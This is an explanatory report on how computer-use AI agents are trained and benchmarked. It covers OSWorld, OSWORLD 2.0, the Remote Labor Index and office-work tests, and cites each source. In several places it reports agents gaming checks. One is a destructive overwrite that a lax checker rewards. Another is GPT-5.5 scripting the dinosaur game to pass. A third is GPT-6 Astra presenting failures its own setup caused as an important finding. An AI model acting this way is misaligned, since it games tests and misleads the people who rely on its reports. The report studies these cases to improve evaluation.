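Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the checker rewards. Suppose an agent has to correct one customer's address and leave the other records alone, but the checker looks only at that customer's record. An agent that pastes the new address into every record gets a 1, the same as an agent that does the task correctly. If three of ten equally long attempts are careful, three overwrite everything and four fail, the average score is 0.6. The careful and destructive attempts both get an advantage of +0.4, so training makes both more likely. If the destructive method is easier to carry out, it will pass the check more often and may eventually replace the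 careful one. In a benchmark, the same faulty checker would only make the score misleading.

*UI-Mate* requires every checker to give 0 to the starting state and 1 to an example of the finished task. The checker in the address example would pass this test, so *UI-Mate* adds two more. One alters a correct result so that it is wrong but still looks plausible, and the checker should reject it. The other produces a correct result by a different route, and the checker should accept it. An altered result in which a second customer's record was overwritten could expose the faulty address checker, but that error has to be anticipated. The developers therefore also examine real attempts for shortcuts and repair the checker when they find one.

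*UI-Mate* uses a model to judge its imitation data. The judge looks throughout the trajectory for evidence of each required result, and does not count the agent's own statement that it finished the job. Researchers are also training models to judge attempts from video, and *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) provides about 53,000 recordings of people and 30 agents. Such a judge could score tasks for which nobody has written a checker, but an agent trained on its scores may learn to make an attempt look successful.

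Checkers that score only completion also give no credit for asking a sensible question. One OSWorld prompt that OpenAI published told the agent that it had full authority to act and should not ask for confirmation, because the test had to run without a person present. If developers used the same setup for training, an agent that stopped to ask would score 0, while one that guessed correctly would score 1. Developers therefore have to use separate training to teach agents when to ask, as OpenAI did for orders and emails.

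### Training on professional work

Office work depends on rules that may not appear on any screen, and the people who know those rules mostly work outside AI companies. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments" and, in October 2026, began working directly with software makers. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) names Ironclad, which sells AI contracting software, as the first partner. The partners help identify difficult, valuable tasks and turn them into problems for training and evaluating models. OpenAI wants its agents to understand a company's business rules, carry out multi-step workflows, and check that the result meets the original requirements.

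Contracts are useful for training tasks because small details can change the correct action. For example, a company may require its finance director to approve any contract with payment terms over 60 days. A training task for this rule would need a test copy of the software, with contracts on both sides of the limit. Its checker would have to confirm that the agent sent every contract over the limit for approval, sent no others, and didn't mark any as approved itself. A checker that looked only for a signed contract would reward an agent for skipping the approval.

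The partnership covers both training and evaluation. An agent that has practised in one company's software should do well there, but those results would be little evidence of how it would do in a rival product it has never used.

AI companies also look for training material from ordinary jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes a project by OpenAI and Handshake AI, a firm that recruits such contractors. A contractor can agree to share a file, but a former employer may own it or consider it confidential, even with names removed. According to the article, it was unclear what contractual safeguards or audits the two companies had.

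### Recording employees at work

In April 2026 Meta told its employees in the United States that it would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots from their work computers, in a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. It said that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, and that it would not use the data for anything else. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no such option on a work laptop, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Bosworth had also described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and staff direct and review them. Meta announced in the same month that it would cut about 10% of its workforce.

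More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the recording. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), citing a BBC story, reported that by early June Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. This gave employees some control over their own recordings but did little to protect colleagues who sent them private messages, because a sender can't pause the recording of the recipient's screen. AgentNet's contributors, by comparison, signed consent forms and could review and edit their recordings before submitting them.

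Later that month, data from the programme became accessible across the company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reported that the material included private conversations, information about employees' performance, and transcriptions. One employee wrote that they were "incensed" that Meta had not locked the data down as promised. Meta said that it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly, but it paused the recording while it investigated. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported the programme as suspended. Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings.

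## Finishing a task: what computer-use benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare agents. Each task comes with a checker, as in reinforcement learning. If the task is to move a meeting to Thursday and tell the three people invited, the checker looks for the meeting in the calendar and for three messages in the sent mail.

An agent that moves the meeting but tells only two people has met three of the four requirements. Under binary completion it fails the task, while under a partial score it earns 75%. For a benchmark of $N$ tasks,

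$$\text{binary} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\prod_{k} c_{jk}, \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k} w_{jk}\,c_{jk},$$

where $c_{jk}$ is 1 if the agent met requirement $k$ of task $j$ and 0 if it did not, and the weights $w_{jk}$ for each task add up to 1. Benchmark developers call these requirements checkpoints.

Partial scores and completion rates can rank agents differently. Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, lists partial scores on *OSWORLD 2.0* of 73.0% for Simular's agent Sai and 66.9% for Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3. But Sai finished 28% of the tasks, and Muse Spark finished 32%.

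Binary completion matters more to someone who wants to leave the agent alone with a job, while the partial score matters more to someone who plans to check the result and finish it. But even for the second person, a partial score can make the agent look more useful than it is, because a single wrong amount in a long report may take a long time to find, even if it can be fixed quickly.

An agent that does nothing can also earn a partial score above zero. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models that could not write tool calls in the format their harness required. Both completed 0% of the tasks involving several applications but scored 4.9% on them, because some checkpoints only confirm that the agent left existing files alone.

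### The first OSWorld

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024. It has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, though testers may leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. According to the benchmark's official page, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model at the time completed 12.2%.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a revised version of OSWorld in July 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on it. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, showed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and a specialised agent from another company at 90.2%. These scores are higher than the human score, but the people were tested on the original tasks.

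The tasks are also easy. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark, gives the example "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Most tasks take a person a few minutes and fewer than ten steps. Many can be done without the graphical interface, so a high score does not always show that an agent can operate one. Success often depends on guessing what an ambiguous instruction meant. According to the review, XLANG Lab also keeps updating the benchmark, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

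*OSWORLD 2.0* argues against concluding from a score of 83.5% that computer use is "largely solved". Epoch AI interprets a near-perfect score more narrowly, to mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Being able to duplicate slides and rename files doesn't show that a model can prepare a month's purchase orders.

### Longer tasks

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a second benchmark to test that kind of work. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 used 318 steps per task on average, up from about 30.

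The developers made the tasks long by choosing parts that depend on one another, so that an early mistake affects later steps, rather than by repeating the same request a hundred times. Three quarters of the tasks involve two or more applications or services, counting any tools the agent chooses itself. The developers built working copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, because real sites change their layouts and block automated visitors.

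Some tasks change while the agent is working. In one, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a chat, and the manager then posts corrections. Other tasks leave out information the agent needs, which it can get only by asking a language model that plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

The tasks reflect professional practice less closely than their subjects might suggest. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do on a large scale. Annotators also drew on online discussions of real work and used genuine documents where they could, but an experienced accountant might still find parts of the accounting tasks odd.

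Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Programs check most of them by inspecting files, databases and the copied websites. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and their judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. Separate checks look for side effects, such as a leaked password.

### Looking for loopholes in the checkers

As in training, a checker can be too lenient or too strict. For example, if the task is to find a walking route, a checker that verifies only the stops will also accept a driving route.

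*OSWORLD 2.0* looked for both kinds of fault. For each task, a coding agent wrote tests for the checker, two people then completed the task, and several strong AI agents attempted it. The paper also examined the agents' runs for unforeseen ways of doing the task, and revised or removed tasks that proved ambiguous or impossible.

Some problems remained. One task was meant to use Chrome's built-in dinosaur game to test whether an agent can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by adding a script to the page that read the game's pixels and played for it. In a visa application task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate was for too little money, asked the user about it, and submitted the form with a corrected one. It still lost credit because the checker mishandled an equivalent version of an answer.

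Faults like these can shift a model's score by several points. Anthropic reported more of them to XLANG Lab and then retested its models with corrected tasks and checkers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a partial score of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5, up from the 70.6% the company had reported earlier.

### Results and costs at launch

The table shows results from the launch of *OSWORLD 2.0*, with each model at its highest reasoning setting and a limit of 500 steps. The last column is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks completed, so it includes the cost of failed attempts.

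| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | $52 |

The best agent failed about four tasks in five. Small differences in the table mean little because there are only 108 tasks. The two Opus models, for example, are only two or three tasks apart.

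GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished more of the tasks. Opus 4.8 did better still, but cost more than twice as much per attempt as Opus 4.7. MiniMax M3 cost only $52 per completed task, but an employer would have to check about 22 attempts to find one good result, and the checking would probably cost more than the model.

The limit on steps also affects the ranking. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Opus 4.7 with a 150-step limit, but about 49% for both with a 500-step limit. In these runs, GPT-5.5 batched its actions while Opus 4.7 took one at a time, so a low limit cuts Opus 4.7 off much earlier in the task.

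### An expense claim

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes one attempt at the expense claim mentioned earlier. The user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and accommodation. The instruction tells the agent roughly where to look but gives none of the amounts. The attempt ran to 493 steps:

1. The agent reads the reimbursement policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare, for example).
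2. It finds the receipts in the user's inbox. One is for four nights in Menlo Park at $461.50 a night, with a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The amount to claim is the total, $2,353.99.
3. It opens an old expense report to get the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
4. It compares the receipts with the user's bank transactions.
5. It writes a short program that assembles three documents of supporting evidence.
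6. It fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents, selects an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

The claim earned 0.76 of the available credit. The agent had used the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Binary completion counts the whole attempt as a failure. Although much of the work was correct, the agent had already submitted the claim with these errors, and the user would have had no reason to look for them.

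The agent had read the allowance rules near the beginning and needed them again hundreds of steps later. It had compared the amounts with the bank records, but it did not check the finished form against the policy, as a careful employee might have done before submitting it.

### How the agents failed

Two strong models failed the purchase-order task for different reasons. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late message that approved one employee's request for Salesforce software. Messages kept arriving while the agents were reading earlier ones, and both models tended to treat their first understanding of the rules as final.

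Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user for information. In the visa task, weaker models submitted applications without the required financial evidence instead of asking the simulated user for it.

Agents also failed by accepting results that only looked right. One agent had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. After 202 steps, it produced a recognisable bracket with the main cylinder at the wrong diameter, and it scored 0.35. The agent had compared its model with a reference picture, which is a poor way to detect an error of a few millimetres.

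*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest at recovering and keeping track of information that isn't in front of them. The examples support this, but the scores do so less clearly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed 3 of the 10 tasks that changed partway through, a higher rate than either achieved across all tasks. The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the researchers' judgement of what caused each failure. Only six tasks required the agent to ask the user something, which is too few to say how often agents ask when they should.

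### Scores since the launch

In July 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that scores on the new benchmark would climb as they had on the old one. They did, but many of the later scores were measured on different tasks or with a different metric than the launch scores. XLANG Lab issued a new release of the tasks in August. OpenAI and Google tested their models on the offline subset of that release, which leaves out tasks that need internet access. Anthropic used the full release with its own further corrections. The table shows the best result at launch and results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Steel.dev.

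| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | August release, corrected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, corrected |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.2% | August release, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | August release, offline subset |
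| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | August release, offline subset |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, while Opus 4.8's 20.6% is a binary completion rate, so the two figures don't show that agents became more than three times as good. The most comparable launch figure to the 72.6% is 54.8%, but it comes from a different set of tasks. The fairest comparison is within the offline subset, where GPT-6 Astra is about two points ahead of Opus 5 and three ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Google reported the best of three runs, which gives Gemini a small advantage.

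Binary completion roughly doubled between June and September, from 20.6% to 41.7%. The corrected tasks explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. They added about 5 points to Opus 5's partial score, while the best partial score rose 23 points over the same period.

Opus 5 has the highest binary score, 44.3%, on the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. The leaderboard also lists a score of 31.4% for Opus 5 with the same settings, with no explanation for the difference. That gap is wider than the one between most rival models, so a single entry is weak evidence about which model is best. As of early December, the leaderboard had no entries for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

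Costs have also fallen. Simular reports $15.70 per task for Sai, which comes to about $56 per completed task, compared with $351 for Opus 4.8 in June.

Even the best agent leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished. Agents are now good at short desktop tasks but much less reliable at jobs that take a person an hour or two, so computer use does not yet seem to be solved.

### Do small errors add up?

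The earlier calculation about missed clicks can be extended to whole tasks. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of $n$ steps is then

$$P = p^{n}.$$

Tasks in the two OSWorld benchmarks average 30 and 318 steps. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete a 30-step task about 74% of the time ($0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$) and a 318-step task about 4% of the time ($0.99^{318} \approx 0.04$). To complete 90% of the 318-step tasks, it could make only one fatal error in about 3,000 steps.

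As with missed clicks, the estimate is too pessimistic if the agent can notice a mistake and repair it. Let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent repairs. The chance of success becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^{n}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 318$, repairing half of all errors raises the success rate from 4% to 20%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 73%. An agent can therefore finish long tasks without being nearly perfect at every step, provided it catches most of its errors in time. Agents put little effort into repairs in *OSWORLD 2.0*, so there is probably room for improvement. Agents can't repair every error, though. They can't unsend an email, and they won't look for an error they have no reason to suspect.

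The assumption of independence is also badly wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would have passed all of them about 0.1% of the time ($0.779^{27} \approx 0.001$), but it completed 41.7% of the tasks. Its failures must therefore cluster, so that some tasks go entirely right and others go wrong in many places. A misunderstanding of the instructions or a program the agent doesn't know how to use could cause such a cluster.

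At launch, agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that analysis completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes. But agents also failed most of the shorter tasks, so length was only part of the difficulty. Agents averaged more than 70% of the credit on only 11% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour. For example, an agent has to judge an edited video from a few still images, while a person can see at once whether it looks right.

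This differs from software engineering, where researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the time a person needs for a task is a good predictor of whether an agent will succeed. A forecast of office automation based only on software engineering tasks could therefore be too optimistic about short, visual jobs.

### Other software and other kinds of work

Both OSWorld benchmarks run on Linux, which few offices use on the desktop. *MacAgentBench* covers 25 applications on macOS. Fu and colleagues wrote 169 basic tasks for it and made four versions of each, with different names, dates and wording, for a total of 676. Nearly 60% of the tasks can involve both the graphical interface and the command line.

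The experiment also shows how much a score depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of the tasks with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, at $0.98 per task. It completed 66.9% with AgentS3, a system in which several agents work together, and 73.7% with OpenClaw, a harness that adds a command line and a library of prepared skills, at $1.35 per task.

Most of OpenClaw's lead came from that library of prepared skills. On tasks the library covered, Opus 4.6 succeeded 89.4% of the time with OpenClaw and 84.3% with AgentS3. On other tasks, it did slightly worse with OpenClaw, at 45.6% versus 48.8%. A company whose work falls outside the library can therefore expect results closer to the second pair of figures.

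*Agents' Last Exam* tests a wider range of professional work, with outcomes that a program can verify, whereas people judge the finished projects in the Remote Labor Index. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks, so it is only partly a test of operating a screen. OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ahead of 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1 of the exam lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score more likely reflects a change in the test than a decline in ability.

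An average score can also hide failure on the hardest tasks. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reported that the model, then newly released, completed none of the exam's most difficult tasks. OpenAI's table gives the same model 48.7% on the whole exam.

Someone deciding whether to delegate a job also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Fu and colleagues gave agents four attempts at each task and counted how many tasks they completed every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw completed 85.2% of the tasks at least once but only 58.6% every time. GPT-5.4, also with OpenClaw, completed 82.8% at least once but only 38.5% every time. GPT-5.4 therefore had mixed results on more than two fifths of the tasks, and a user who had seen it succeed once could easily have trusted it too much.

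## Doing paid work: from single tasks to whole projects

OSWorld 2.0 and similar benchmarks consist of tasks, but most predictions about AI and employment concern jobs. A task is work with one defined result, such as drawing a chart from a spreadsheet. A project combines several tasks into something a client has ordered, such as an illustrated annual report. A job is a continuing role in which a person handles many tasks and projects, decides which come first, works with colleagues, and deals with mistakes discovered months later.

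Anyone who infers from high benchmark scores that agents will take over jobs relies on something like this argument:

1. Agents can complete the tasks that make up a certain kind of work.
2. An agent that can complete the tasks can complete the projects they belong to.
3. An agent that can complete the projects can do the job.
4. So an employer can give the job to an agent.

Researchers have tested agents on many professional tasks and on some whole projects, but hardly ever on anything resembling a job.

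### Professional tasks

OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark around 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and international health standards that the agent has to find online. Human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reported a top score of 74% as of February, made up of the 60% of comparisons in which experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work and the 14% they called a tie.

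Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has more recent results from its own version of GDPval. This version compares models with one another instead of with people, so it can't show whether the 74% has risen. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too early.

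APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, with tasks that take an expert about two hours. The agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files and unrelated projects. For example, it might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains another client's papers and the privacy laws of other countries. An AI model checks the result against a list of requirements. The best score in February was 30%. By late September, Mercor, the company behind the test, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on its *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard, each with a margin of error of almost five points. Mercor has revised the tasks, which may account for some of the increase.

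AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests business workflows. OpenAI reported scores of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis ran its own implementation of the benchmark and measured 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the two versions produce such different scores, an employer can't use either to determine what share of its workflows an agent could handle.

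These scores support the first premise fairly well for office tasks with complete instructions. But GDPval gives the agent a full description of the task and any files it needs, while an employee often has to ask colleagues what the task involves and where to find the files.

### Whole projects for real clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on complete projects. The researchers, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of the projects as samples of past work from people on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, any files the freelancer started from, and the finished work. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. Together the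 projects took over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000.

Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. They vote on whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work passes. Mazeika and colleagues had tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy the checklist and still look unprofessional.

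A second freelancer would presumably fall short of the first on some projects, so the human level is below 100%. The judges also spend only about 11 minutes on each comparison and could easily miss a wrong measurement in a building plan. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy because almost every AI deliverable failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

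Outsiders can examine only 10 of the projects because the researchers keep the other 230 private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* entry in its benchmark catalogue "Not enough info".

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the index's total value. Across all the agents, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

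In 14.8% of deliverables, the parts did not match. For example, a house might look different from one 3D view to the next. Each view could pass as a separate task, but an architect could not give the set to a client. This is direct evidence that an agent may be able to do each task in a project without being able to do the whole project.

### The July 2026 results

The table shows how the best scores have changed. The last three rows come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the project counts are calculated from the percentages.

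| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1% instead of 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the researchers could evaluate only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, while 15.8% matches 38 out of 240. The team most likely evaluated the other 22 projects later and accepted three of them. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

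Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, one of the two official leaderboards, ranked Fable 5 first in late July. Neither of the organisations that run the leaderboards appears to have published a score for a newer model, so the best figure is over four months old and may well be too low for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5's score would also have a margin of error of about five points either way if the projects were a random sample of similar work.

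The July agents worked under much better conditions than those at the launch. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The July agents had up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, such as Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The team gave both coding tools a way to see and operate the screen.

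The team also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

Better conditions therefore explain some of the rise since October, but probably not most of it. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents, yet it completed only 3.75% of the projects. Opus 4.8 had the same tools as Fable 5 and completed about half as many projects. Fable 5 had a larger budget, at $150 per project compared with $50, but it also costs more per token.

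The agents may also have done worse because they worked on a Linux desktop. Professional programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so the agents had to use substitutes. They might do better on a designer's own computer.

### What a success rate of 16% is worth

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects would be if clients used AI wherever it succeeds. They call this autoflation:

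$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \min(H_j, A_j)}{\sum_j H_j},$$

where $H_j$ is the professional's price for project $j$ and $A_j$ is the cost of the cheapest AI that completes it. If no AI completes the project, $A_j$ is infinite and the client pays the professional.

Suppose a client has ten projects at $200 each, and an agent attempts all of them at $50 per attempt and succeeds on two. Under the formula, the total is two projects at $50 plus eight at $200, or $1,700, a saving of 15%. But the formula leaves out the $400 spent on the eight failed attempts. Including it brings the total to $2,100, which is 5% more than hiring freelancers for everything. Someone also has to check which projects were good enough.

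At this success rate, an agent saves money only if attempts are very cheap or the client can predict which projects suit it. As a rough guide, the early successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing, and interactive charts that needed only code.

### Why an automated judge was too generous

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an agent. The agent inspected the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted the acceptance threshold until the agent's overall pass rate for four older systems matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%.

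With that threshold, the automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects (43), while people accepted 6.25% (15), so people rejected at least 28 of the projects the judge accepted. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%. The judge is useful for comparing models, because it ranked them in nearly the right order, but not for estimating how much work they can do.

One architecture project shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client supplied a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, furniture options, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would normally build a 3D model of the room and use software to render the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge that looks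 only at the picture would miss these problems. It has to open the model in the right program and inspect the geometry, but agents are still poor at operating such software.

The threshold may have made matters worse. The older systems often failed in obvious ways, such as leaving files out, and a judge can learn to reject such work without being able to recognise subtler faults. The critic, another AI reviewer, had also reviewed the newer models' work, and work that satisfies one AI reviewer may be more likely to satisfy the next, whether or not it would satisfy a client.

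The human judgements are the better evidence here, even though the judges work quickly. Any company that uses one agent to approve another's work has the same problem, because the reviewing agent may miss the faults that the first agent missed.

### Longer projects were not harder

Agents did worse on *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks that take people longer, but their success on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased.

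The variety of the projects explains part of this. A skilled musician can transcribe music quickly, but current models can't do it well. Yet the same models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. When an index mixes such fields, the hours a person needs for a project are a weak predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

The hours also measure different things in the two benchmarks. Brand and Burnham suggest that the freelance projects take a long time because multimedia work involves many fiddly details. One of the longest public examples, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours. A program can repeat some kinds of detail very quickly. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, by contrast, later steps depend on earlier ones, so a longer task gives the agent more chances to lose track.

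Success rates could still fall with project length within each field, even though the overall rate is flat. For example, AI could do worse on long coding projects than on short ones, but this wouldn't show in the overall rate if the longer projects tended to be in fields that suit AI. Each model also had only 15 to 38 successes to divide among the different lengths. The result is good evidence against using human completion time to predict success across all remote work, but it provides little evidence about any single profession.

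### From projects to a job

A score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not show that an agent could do a remote job. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that depends on a team, such as project management. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions are reasonable because a benchmark has to give every agent the same project and give the judges something to inspect, but an employee can't leave out those parts of the job.

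Brand and Burnham make a similar objection to GDPval, APEX-Agents and the index. In all three, the agent receives one fixed request, works alone, and submits its results once. They conclude that high scores would show that agents are useful assistants for separate pieces of work, but not that they can replace people in whole jobs.

Preparing a company's monthly accounts from a complete folder of invoices would make a good benchmark task. A bookkeeper doing the actual job might also have to tactfully chase a colleague for missing invoices, decide what can wait when the director suddenly needs a cash forecast for the bank, and remember or reconstruct why they treated a payment as a loan when an auditor asks six months later. None of these tests covers all of that, and none covers responsibility over months.

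Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

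In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the written report could easily have believed this, though an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newest models still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and neither did the four other models tested. However, Epoch AI had earlier removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes automation look further away than it is. The sample is also small, and research at one organisation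 is not typical office work.

The chart example suggests that employers will give agents parts of jobs before whole jobs. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer, so even an AI that matched experts at nearly all computer work would leave a lot of work for people.

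OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding, but the finding illustrates a limit of the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on a fixed set of past projects. Agents could complete more of those projects while clients start to order different ones.

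Mazeika and colleagues doubt that new kinds of work would protect people for long. Calculators replaced people who did arithmetic but couldn't do the jobs those people took next, whereas an AI with general skills might learn the new work as well. This is a serious argument about a future system that could do all of today's remote work, but it applies less to current agents, whose abilities are so uneven that they can write a good report and still fail to transcribe a tune.

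## Where agents run and whose accounts they use

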